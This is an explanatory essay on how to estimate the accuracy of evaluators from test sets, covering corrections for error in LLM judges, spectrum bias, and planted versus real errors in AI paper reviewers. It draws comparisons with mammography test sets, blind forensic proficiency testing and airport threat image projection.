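Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Suppose a judge flags 20% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true fault rate is then (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. In 1,000 answers, about 176 are faulty. The judge flags 159 of these and 41 of the sound ones, which makes 200. The correction improves the estimate of the total but doesn't show which 41 flags are wrong.

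The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as in the labelled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if they differ between two models under comparison, the corrected figures can rank the worse model higher. The share of faulty items can differ between the labelled set and the real work, so a tester can use a labelled set with many more faults.

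### How many labels a tester needs

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled items from the flagged rate. If the judge flags 21% of the labelled items as faulty and people flag 18%, the tester subtracts three percentage points. Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the correction does from the same labels, but the labelled items must be a random sample of the work being assessed.

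For the judge in the example, the 95% margins of error on the fault rate would be about:

| Random items that people label | Labels alone | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.5 points | ±5.4 points | ±4.7 points |
| 200 | ±5.3 points | ±3.8 points | ±3.3 points |
| 500 | ±3.3 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.4 points | ±1.7 points | ±1.5 points |

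These figures assume that the judge has also assessed a very large number of unlabelled items. About 200 labels are then enough to estimate the fault rate to within four percentage points. Measuring the judge's sensitivity takes many more, because only faulty items count towards it. A random sample of 200 would include about 35 faulty items, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten points. Getting within five points would take about 140 faulty items, or nearly 800 random ones. Faults made by hand are easier to obtain, but the MBABench results show how much testing on them can overstate a judge's sensitivity.

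Many published checks are smaller. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) compared one of its AI judges with people on 30 items and found 70% agreement. If those items are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 52% to 83%, so the judge could be fairly good or little better than a coin toss.

A weak judge may not be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of users' votes between pairs of AI answers, was good enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping the judge's verdicts or improving the judge if the squared correlation between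 its verdicts and people's is below 0.2. It also recommends adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data, since a judge tuned on the labelled items would look better on them than on the rest.

Testers can reduce the number of labels they need by choosing carefully which items to label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) drew 20 possible samples and kept the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models was closest to its agreement with them on the whole set. People then labelled only that sample. On average, estimating the judge's agreement with people took 32.5% fewer labels this way. Many verdicts on the same piece of work provide less information than the same number of verdicts on different pieces. The 1,152 verdicts on real attempts at MBABench-2.0 come from only 12 spreadsheets by four agents, so one unusual spreadsheet could affect about a hundred verdicts.

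## Difficulty and the mix of cases in a test set

The AI judge that graded financial spreadsheets missed far more violations in real attempts than in hand-made examples. Medicine has long had a similar problem, because diagnostic tests usually detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it covers too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. This error is usually called spectrum bias.

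Accuracy estimates for human evaluators can have the same bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews three studies of police officers trained to recognise drug use. In one, a laboratory study by Bigelow, officers were worse at spotting people who had taken a low dose of a drug than those who had taken a high dose. But the accuracy figures Bigelow highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. The other two studies included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving.

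Spectrum bias differs from a change in prevalence. Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. In a batch of 1,000 items:

| Batch | Faulty items | Share of faults that are easy | Sensitivity | Faults missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 | 80% | 82% | 90 | 89% |
| Rarer faults, same mix | 100 | 80% | 82% | 18 | 48% |
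| As many faults, harder mix | 500 | 20% | 43% | 285 | 81% |
| Rarer faults, harder mix | 100 | 20% | 43% | 57 | 32% |

Sensitivity stays at 82% if only prevalence changes, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can work out how far to trust the flags. But if the mix becomes harder, sensitivity falls to 43% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30), and nobody could predict that drop from the overall score on the test set alone.

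In practice, prevalence and difficulty often change together. Many diseases range continuously from clearly absent to clearly present, so a group with more disease may also have more severe disease. *The spectrum effect* uses that name rather than "spectrum bias" because it is normal for accuracy to vary between groups. In the example, 30% is the correct figure for hard errors, but it would be a mistake to quote 82% for work with a different mix of cases.

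### Why test sets lean easy

A tester needs a correct answer for every gold item, and the hardest items tend to have the least certain answers. Many testers drop items on which experts disagree, as happened to nearly half of the First Proof solutions that could have gone into a test set. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an AI judge labelled 152 responses according to whether a model had held its position under pressure, partly given way or given way completely. Most of their disagreements were about partial cases, so dropping disputed items would mostly remove those. On 30 items labelled by two people, the two agreed with each other about as poorly (a kappa of 0.395) as they did with the judge (0.405 to 0.469). Dropping the disputed items would raise the judge's measured accuracy, but the judge would still have to label such cases in use.

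*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately makes this kind of cut to illustrate the bias. From 856 results in a study of COVID-19 antibody tests, it removes the 241 with intermediate readings, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives.

Testers also favour items that are easy to check. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses an AI judge to mark models' answers to exam questions. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of a simple matching program, which worked only on the 227 of 339 questions whose answers are whole numbers. The program could extract a final answer from only 74% of the responses to those questions. The judge and the program agreed on 99.3% of the responses that the program could read, but this is weak evidence of how well the judge marks the unreadable responses or the other questions, which may well be harder to mark.

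Planted errors have to be unambiguous, so testers tend to choose simple ones. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts. The program found 67 of 68 planted errors, all of them fake citation commands or broken cross-references, and raised no false alarms. When the full program ran on real papers, an AI judge assessed 379 of its top findings and considered 14% true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from looking up references in databases, which the test with planted errors had not covered.

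### Second passes and corrected estimates

A hard mix also reduces the value of a second check. Suppose the evaluator from the table reads work with 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones. It finds 19 of the easy ones and 24 of the hard ones, leaving 57 errors, 56 of them hard. A second evaluator with the same abilities, whose chance misses are independent of the first's, would find about 18 of these, or 31%. An identical second pass would find none. Someone who applied the test score of 82% to every error would expect two passes to find 97% of them, but the two passes would find between 43% and 61%.

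The mix also affects the correction formula for a judge's known errors. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 20% of answers, and a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 gave a corrected fault rate of 17.6%. If the judge's sensitivity on real answers is only 0.50, the fault rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.45, or 33.3%. The evaluator in the table would show this drop in sensitivity if 92% of the faults in the labelled set were easy but only 31% of the faults in real work were. Labelling more items with the same mix would narrow the margin of error around 17.6% but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

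### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on planted and natural errors. The reviewer uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which reads a paper once for an outline and once for detail before writing a review.

To plant the errors, the researchers took 257 papers from five AI conferences. One AI model mapped each paper as a network linking evidence and methods to the claims they support. Another model then rewrote a passage to contradict one point in the network. The researchers treated a contradiction as more serious when fewer links separated that point from a main claim. One of the more serious edits made a paper say its method needed extensive training, when the original said it needed none. A less serious edit to the same paper changed technical settings, such as raising the number of steps from two to five.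 This process produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction.

With four reviews per paper, the system found 73% of the contradictions of main claims, 47% of those one link away and 21% of those four links away. Overall, it found 41%. Serious contradictions may be easier to find because authors usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered claim contradicts several other passages, while a changed setting may not contradict any.

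The natural errors came from 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, with a note giving the reason. OpenAI's o3 model compared each review with the note, first requiring exactly the same problem and then accepting a similar one. Teo and colleagues ran three other AI reviewers on both sets:

| System | Planted, main claims | Planted, all | Withdrawn papers, loose match | Withdrawn papers, exact match |
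|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system, one review | 61% | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| AgentReview | 15% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| AI Reviewer | 11% | 7% | 14% | 9% |
| LLM-Review | 15% | 6% | 5% | 2% |

The table gives the system's planted-error results for a single review because the test on withdrawn papers seems to have used only one review. The system detected 61% of the errors planted in main claims and 26% or 16% of real errors, but several factors besides whether the errors were planted could explain part of that drop.

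Some withdrawal notes are too vague for an exact match. One says only that Lemma 9 has a flaw. The system's review said that the proof relied on Lemma 9, whose correctness was "not convincingly established". o3 did not count this as an exact match. The loose rule is meant to credit such reviews, but it may also credit a review that casts doubt on the right lemma without identifying the error. The real rate is therefore probably between 16% and 26%.

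The fields also differ, since the planted errors were in AI papers and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. The system found 35% of the errors in the 31 withdrawn computer science papers by the loose match and 16% by the exact match, compared with 25% and 17% in the 105 mathematics papers. Field may therefore explain some of the gap under the loose match, but none of it under the exact match.

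Length matters too, because the system reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text and can't find any mistake after that. On the 90 withdrawn papers of ten pages or fewer, it found 32% of the errors by the loose match and 18% by the exact one. Only nine of these papers were in computer science, and it found six of their errors by the loose match and two by the exact one. Nine papers are too few to show whether a gap would remain if field and length were both the same.

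The size of the gap also depends on which planted errors are used for comparison. A single review found 28% of all the planted contradictions, about the same as the loose figure for withdrawn papers. The 61% for main claims is not necessarily a better match, even though withdrawn papers have serious errors. A fatal flaw can be as serious as a false main claim but much harder to find, because it can lie in one step of a long proof and contradict nothing else in the paper.

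Teo and colleagues write that all the systems did worse on real errors than on planted ones. Their figures don't fully support this, since AgentReview found 18% of the real errors by the loose match but only 15% of the planted contradictions of main claims. The planted errors did exaggerate the differences between systems. Teo and colleagues' system found about four times as many of the planted contradictions as its nearest rival, but only 1.4 times as many real errors by the loose match.

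Two weaknesses in the planted test may bias its results in opposite directions. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters thought 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. But o3 recognised only 87% of the detections that the researchers had confirmed by hand in 50 reviews, so the test probably undercounted the contradictions the system found.

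### Benchmarks of real errors

Collections of natural errors are also selective. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a set called SPOT from withdrawal notes and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They first kept only comments that pinpointed a specific passage, which left about 27,000. They then removed older papers and errors that a reader could confirm only with outside evidence, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. The set leaves out errors that are diffuse or disputed, and any that no reader has noticed.

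The best model in 2025, o3, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. Its results depended heavily on the type of error. Over four runs, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, which did worse overall, found 44% of them. Duplicated figures dominated the collection at first, but Son and colleagues removed many to balance the set. If they had kept the original mix, o3's total would have been lower.

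In SPOT, o3 found an average of 18% of the real errors in one run and 38% in four. If every error had been equally hard and the runs independent, four runs would have found 56%. Some errors must therefore be much harder for o3 than others.

Newer systems do much better on mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%) from a single prompt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%).

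These scores are not comparable with o3's 21%, because the subset has no duplicated figures and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The closest earlier comparison is o3's 63% on equations and proofs, though that test used four runs and a stricter grader. The tool also uses Google Search in its last step, which could turn up a retraction notice. For this reason, Teo and colleagues switched off web search in their test on withdrawn papers.

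Jayaram and colleagues also let authors use the tool before submitting to two conferences. At the machine learning conference ICML, 35% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said the tool had found significant errors in their theory. Such reports are a source of natural errors that no journal or reader has already filtered, but they leave out any errors the tool missed.

### AI judges and harder items

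AI judges also do worse on harder items. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can detect wrong citations in legal documents. In court opinions, the models caught nearly all the easy errors, 74% to 93% of the medium ones and 37% to 61% of the hard ones. The hard errors cited the right case but pointed to the wrong passage. No model had both a high detection rate on hard errors and few false alarms.

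The difficulty of a question is different from the difficulty of spotting an error in its answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 AI models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. They counted a problem as hard if few of the models could solve it. On hard problems, judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions (lower specificity), but their ability to reject wrong solutions did not change predictably. That ability depended more on which model had made the mistake, because stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. A test set of an older model's mistakes may therefore overstate how well a judge will catch a newer model's mistakes.

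Whether a judge can grade a question that it cannot answer depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were generally better judges of tasks they were better at solving. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, since a judge only has to look for repeated numbers, but checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study by Krumdick and colleagues, in which judges' performance changed significantly depending on whether they could answer the question themselves.

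*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, which found that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they don't have the correct answer. Giving the judge an answer key may not be enough. When researchers in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones, judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the new references. A judge with a false belief could overrule a correct answer key in the same way.

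*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of statistically correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. Developers of the newest models are often in this situation, because their models may be better than any available judge.

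### Reporting by difficulty and reweighting

A tester can reduce spectrum bias by sorting items by difficulty, reporting results for each level separately, and weighting the levels to match their share of real work.

The difficulty of test cases must be measured independently of the evaluator being tested. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) divides students' answers into five levels of difficulty. The accuracy of five AI graders falls with each level, to between 2% and 17% at the hardest. But the difficulty estimates come from the graders' own results, so the hardest level was bound to contain answers they had graded incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by the share of models that can solve a problem. This avoids some of the circularity because it uses solving rather than judging, but it works only for problems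 with a definite answer.

How hard a case is for people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that people and AI judges had trouble with different summaries, even where they broadly agreed about quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), some judges that usually agreed with people made many mistakes on dummy answers, such as a bare "Yes" or "Sure", that a person would reject immediately. The severity of an error is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find, since Zubeldia and colleagues' critics found spelling mistakes more often than some much more serious errors.

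*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* notes that STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic studies, endorses estimates of how accuracy varies between groups of patients. Reporting each difficulty level of a test set separately requires enough items at every level. Estimating a sensitivity of 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 hard errors. Teo and colleagues had only 18 contradictions six links from a main claim. Their system found 39% of these, compared with 15% of those five links away, and they attribute the jump to the small sample.

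Reweighting also requires the mix of faults in real work. If *w*ₖ is the share of real faults at level *k* and *s*ₖ is the evaluator's sensitivity there, its overall sensitivity is

*s* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

For the evaluator in the table, misjudging the share of easy faults by ten percentage points changes the result by 6.5 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to estimates of a model's fault rate, and includes a version in which the judge's error rates can differ between groups of outputs.

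The best way to learn the mix is to have specialists check a random sample of real work much more thoroughly than the evaluator does. The errors that the evaluator finds overstate the share of easy ones. In the work with 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones, it finds 19 and 24, so 44% of its finds are easy although only 20% of the errors are. Litvak suggests dividing the number of finds of each type by the evaluator's sensitivity to that type. Here, that gives 19 / 0.95 = 20 easy errors and 24 / 0.30 = 80 hard ones, which is the true mix.

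But the calculation works only if those sensitivities hold for natural errors. Suppose the 30% came from planted errors and the evaluator catches only 15% of natural hard ones. It would find 12 of the 80, and the calculation would give a total of 40 hard errors. The tester would then estimate overall sensitivity at 52% when it was 31%.

Litvak points out that the method fails completely for types of error that no system can catch, and doubts that it would work yet. If the same work had 50 more errors of this type, the evaluator's real sensitivity would be 29% (43 of 150), but the calculation would still give 43% because it leaves out errors that nobody finds.

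## Do test scores predict performance on real cases in radiology, forensics and airport screening?

Mammography readers, fingerprint examiners and airport screeners all judge images, and their employers test them on images with known answers. In mammography, the correct answer for a real case is usually known within a year or two, because a missed cancer causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan, so researchers can compare readers' test scores with their results in the clinic. Nobody may ever discover a wrong fingerprint match or a knife missed at an airport, so some laboratories and airports hide test cases among the real ones.

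A test can misstate how accurate people are at work and still rank them correctly. If its cases are unusually hard, everyone will score lower than they do at work, but the best readers may still score highest. An employer choosing between readers needs the ranking, but a patient deciding how far to trust an all-clear needs to know how accurate the reader is at work.

### Mammography test sets

In breast screening, readers examine X-ray images (mammograms) of women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. Only about seven women in 1,000 have cancer, so it can take years of audit to tell a good reader from a poor one. Test sets are quicker. Britain's screening programme has used one such scheme, PERFORMS, since 1991. Each set contains mammograms from 60 women, a much higher proportion of whom have cancer than in real screening. Taking part is mandatory, according to *The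 evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, which also tested an AI system on ten of the sets.

*Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 1999) compared the test and clinical results of 27 American mammographers. Rutter and Taplin published the work as a journal article in 2000. The test used mammograms from 113 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and included many that the original reader had got wrong. In the clinic, the mammographers had read an average of 1,890 mammograms each over four years, only about 15 of them from women with cancer.

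Rutter's model separates a reader's readiness to call a mammogram suspicious from the ability to tell cancer from its absence:

log-odds of a positive reading = θ + α*D*,

where *D* is ½ if the woman has cancer and −½ if she does not. A reader with a high θ calls many mammograms positive whether or not there is cancer, and a reader with a high α separates the two groups well. The average values imply a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85% in the test, compared with 90% and 89% in the clinic. Readers' θ in the test correlated at 0.22 with their θ in the clinic, but the correlation for α was −0.03. The test may therefore have shown who recalled more women, but it gave no sign of who was better at finding cancer. With so few readers and cancers, the interval for α runs from −0.48 to 0.45, which leaves room for a moderate relation.

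Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, tested 83 American radiologists on sets of about 110 cases. Some sets had 15 cancers and others had 30, and in some the cancers were harder to see. The correlations between test and clinical results were about 0.15 overall, close to zero for the sets with 30 cancers, and highest for the sets with few, hard cancers. Hard cancers should help because a cancer that everybody finds cannot separate good readers from poor ones. Miglioretti and colleagues could not explain why fewer cancers should also help.

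The largest study, *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021), compared the cancers that 536 readers in England missed in the PERFORMS test with those they missed in real screening. Two readers examine every mammogram in England, and the study counted a real miss when the first reader missed a cancer that the second caught. It did not count cancers that both readers missed.

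| Study | Readers | Measure compared between test and clinic | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter | 27 | Sensitivity | 0.19 (−0.27 to 0.59) |
| Rutter | 27 | Specificity | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.62) |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, all sets | Up to 83 | Sensitivity | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36) |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, all sets | Up to 83 | Specificity | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, few and hard cancers | Up to 36 | Sensitivity | 0.46 (0.16 to 0.69) |
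| Chen and colleagues | 536 | Cancers missed | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) |

Miglioretti and colleagues also cite two smaller studies with higher figures, 0.29 to 0.41 among 39 British readers and 0.30 to 0.57 among 20 Australian readers. Both ranges include only the statistically significant measures, so they probably overstate the relation.

### Why the correlations are weak

Much of the weakness in the figures for sensitivity comes from the small number of real cancers. The radiologists in Miglioretti and colleagues' main comparison had each read an average of 26 mammograms from women with cancer. For a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87%, luck alone would make the measured figure vary by about 6.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). A test with 30 cancers has a similar error, about 7.3 points at a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose radiologists' true sensitivities have a standard deviation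 of 5 points, and the test measures exactly the same ability as the clinic. The correlation to expect is then

0.05² / √((0.05² + 0.066²)(0.05² + 0.073²)) ≈ 0.34.

Even a test that measured exactly the right ability would therefore look like a weak predictor, and an observed correlation of 0.15 could reflect an underlying correlation of about 0.4.

Luck cannot explain the low figure for specificity in the same study, because the radiologists had each read an average of 3,554 mammograms without cancer. A more likely reason is that they knew they were being tested. No patient is actually called back after a test, so radiologists may recall more or fewer cases than usual, and the size of the change may vary between them. Their specificity ranged from 30% to 97% in the tests and from 72% to 98% in the clinic, although harder test cases probably account for some of the wider spread.

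Chen and colleagues' conclusion that PERFORMS accurately reflects real performance is too strong. A correlation of 0.23 means the test accounts for about 5% of the variation in recorded misses. If both results follow a normal distribution, 18% of the readers in the worst tenth on the test would also be in the worst tenth in the clinic, compared with 10% by chance.

PERFORMS is better at identifying a group of weaker readers than at identifying individual ones. Among 452 English readers, the 56 whom the scheme had flagged for unusually low scores between 2013 and 2016 found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, while the others found 7.9. That difference is a reason to offer the flagged group training, but a low score is weak evidence that any one reader does worse in real screening.

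*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher correlation, but for a different outcome. For 41 Australian readers, test sensitivity correlated at 0.69 with the change in their cancer detection rate between the two years before the test and the two years after it. This does not show that high scorers found more cancers than low scorers. Test specificity correlated at −0.53 with the same change, and the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from normal cases, had almost no correlation with it (0.07). As in Rutter's study, the test seems to have measured readers' readiness to recall patients more than their skill.

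The 0.69 result also needs to be replicated with other readers. A reader with the median workload finds about 20 cancers a year, so chance alone would make the difference between one two-year average and another vary by about 12 cancers per 10,000 women. The readers who improved gained about 10 per 10,000, which is within that variation.

### The laboratory effect

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in an experiment. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. On average, they had been significantly more accurate in the clinic, and they had differed less from one another there.

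Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs that readers' test verdicts do match their clinical ones. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own cases as a test. Their new verdicts agreed with their old ones at 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so the test reproduced clinical verdicts almost as well as a second reading could. Agreement was lowest when readers did not have the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison.

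Readers tended to have higher sensitivity in this test than in the clinic, but that could be because of how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50%. Readers normally miss far fewer than half of all cancers, so many of those misses must have been due to chance, and a second look would catch some of them. Five other readers who examined one of these sets found 70% of its cancers both times.

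In Miglioretti and colleagues' study, sensitivity averaged 87% in the clinic and 69% in the tests, but the test cases were harder. On the same mammograms, sensitivity was 72% to 83% in the tests and 73% to 83% in the clinic, where mostly different radiologists had read them. The harder cases therefore seem to have lowered the scores more than the test setting did. The three studies differ even on the direction of the effect, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't convert a test score into a clinical one.

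### Fingerprint evidence in court

Fingerprint examiners compare marks from crime scenes with the prints of known people. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court told trial judges to consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, explains that criminal courts kept admitting forensic evidence without error rates. The courts relied on earlier rulings and on examiners' testimony that their methods worked, and experts commonly claimed a "zero error rate". The courts in effect treated examiners' standing and experience as proof of accuracy.

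In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of fingerprints with known answers. The researchers count the errors without trying to work out how each examiner reached a verdict. The council wanted to know how often examiners wrongly match prints from different people and how often they recognise prints from the same person. It specified that the prints should be similar in quality to those in real cases, that nobody in contact with the examiners should know the answers, and that the organisers should have no stake in the result.

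The council found only two such studies of fingerprints, and their error rates were well above what it thought most jurors would expect. Participants in the larger study, which the FBI Laboratory published in 2011, were told they were being tested. The paper says that participants in an ideal study would not know this, but that hiding physical test evidence among the real cases of many laboratories would be too complex to be feasible.

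Accredited forensic laboratories take declared proficiency tests, in which analysts know that they are being tested. Evidence from medical laboratories suggests that such tests can overstate performance on ordinary work. The US Centers for Disease Control compared declared tests with blind ones, which were disguised as ordinary samples. Most laboratories had perfect scores on the declared tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. For the declared tests, some had used their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory.

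According to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, a 1977 national study of crime laboratories found more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples, which analysts didn't know were tests, than on declared ones. Extra effort may not be the only reason that scores on declared tests are high. Several scholars cited in *Blind testing in firearms* think those tests are too easy.

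### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed blind test cases into its ordinary casework since 2015. For a fingerprint case, its quality division invents a suspect and gives the case a police incident number. Staff volunteers, whose prints are in the local database under false names, press their fingers on a clean surface. The division dusts the marks with powder, lifts them with tape and sticks them to the cards the police use. The cards then go through the police property room like any others. Case managers handle contact with the police, so an examiner cannot easily discover that the investigating officer knows nothing about the case.

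By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 blind samples in six disciplines, and analysts had spotted only 51 of them. Outsiders find it harder to make test cases look real. In a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners recognised three of 21 blind cases because the requests included cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was rare in real requests.

In *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) report that examiners never linked any of 376 blind prints to the wrong person, but reached the correct conclusion on only about half of them. The usual reason was the database search, which gives examiners a short list of candidates. The true source was in the database for 302 of the prints but appeared on the list for only about 126, and examiners made the correct link for 124 of those.

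When the right person was on the list, examiners therefore made the link 98% of the time, while the laboratory as a whole linked 41% of the prints whose source was in the database. A declared test in which every examiner receives the same pairs of prints can measure only the examiner's part. There were no false matches, which would matter most to a defendant, but the evidence is limited because only 74 prints came from people missing from the database. An error rate of 4% on such prints would still produce no errors about one time in 20.

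These results are for the laboratory as a whole, so they do not show whether examiners who do well on declared tests also do well on blind ones. Blind cases, like other test sets, may also differ in difficulty from real cases. For example, marks that volunteers leave on a clean, smooth surface may be easier or harder to match than marks that burglars leave on a window frame.

### Inconclusive verdicts

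An examiner who cannot decide may report that the evidence is inconclusive. In the Houston fingerprint results, this meant that the examiner thought the print too poor to search. The error rate then depends on whether the tester counts such a verdict as acceptable, leaves it out or counts it as an error. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary of the same study by a forensic statistics centre, gives results for prints that software graded as good, bad or ugly. They lead to these error rates:

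| Print quality | Prints | Inconclusive | Error rate if inconclusive is acceptable | If left out | If an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 5% | 28% | 29% | 32% |
| Bad | 114 | 3% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Ugly | 126 | 17% | 52% | 63% | 69% |

Whether inconclusive verdicts count as acceptable changes the error rate by about five percentage points for good prints and 17 for ugly ones. Counting them as acceptable therefore makes the hardest prints look easier than they were.

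The problem can be worse in other disciplines. Houston's firearms examiners gave 570 verdicts in 51 blind cases up to June 2021, and the laboratory found none of them unsatisfactory. But it accepted inconclusive verdicts, and the examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would also have had no unsatisfactory verdicts.

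Counting every inconclusive verdict as an error would also be unfair, because a smudged print may not contain enough detail for anyone to decide. The tester knows who left the print but not whether a competent examiner could have reached a conclusion. Deciding that takes a panel of experts, whose answer is a consensus label. Publishing inconclusive verdicts separately avoids having to choose how to count them and lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. But examiners who know they are being tested may still answer "inconclusive" more often than they would at work to avoid mistakes, which is another reason to use blind tests.

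### Airport screening and rare targets

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which almost no bag contains. Many airports test screeners with threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search. The system then reveals that the weapon was not real and records a hit or a miss, so each projected image is in effect a gold item.

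Projection also supplies the positive cases that mammography audits lack. If a screener finds 80% of 200 projected weapons, the hit rate is accurate to within about six percentage points. But there is little data on real weapons to compare it with, because airports rarely learn about the ones that got through. The nearest substitute is a covert test, another known-answer test in which an inspector tries to carry a dummy weapon through the checkpoint.

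The frequency of projected images may affect how well screeners do, because people seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Some of the evidence comes from a radiology experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described by Miglioretti and colleagues. The experimenters slipped 100 cancer cases into ordinary clinical work slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at 1%, and six radiologists missed 30% of them. When the same cases appeared in a test set in which half the women had cancer, the radiologists missed 12%.

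The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything come to expect nothing, and so demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. But Miglioretti and colleagues point out that the two readings took place in different settings, so rarity may not be the whole cause. Other results do not fit the explanation well. Rutter's mammographers were, if anything, less inclined to call a mammogram positive in the test than in the clinic, even though cancer was far more common in the test, but the test cases were also harder. In an experiment with chest images at five levels of prevalence, 14 radiologists separated normal from abnormal images equally well at every level. They were also more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, the reverse of what a stricter threshold would produce.

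If rarity has this effect on airport screeners, projected images could help them catch real weapons by showing them weapons more often. The benefit might not extend to weapons that look different from the projected ones, and a hit rate measured while projection was running would overstate screeners' performance after an airport switched it off.

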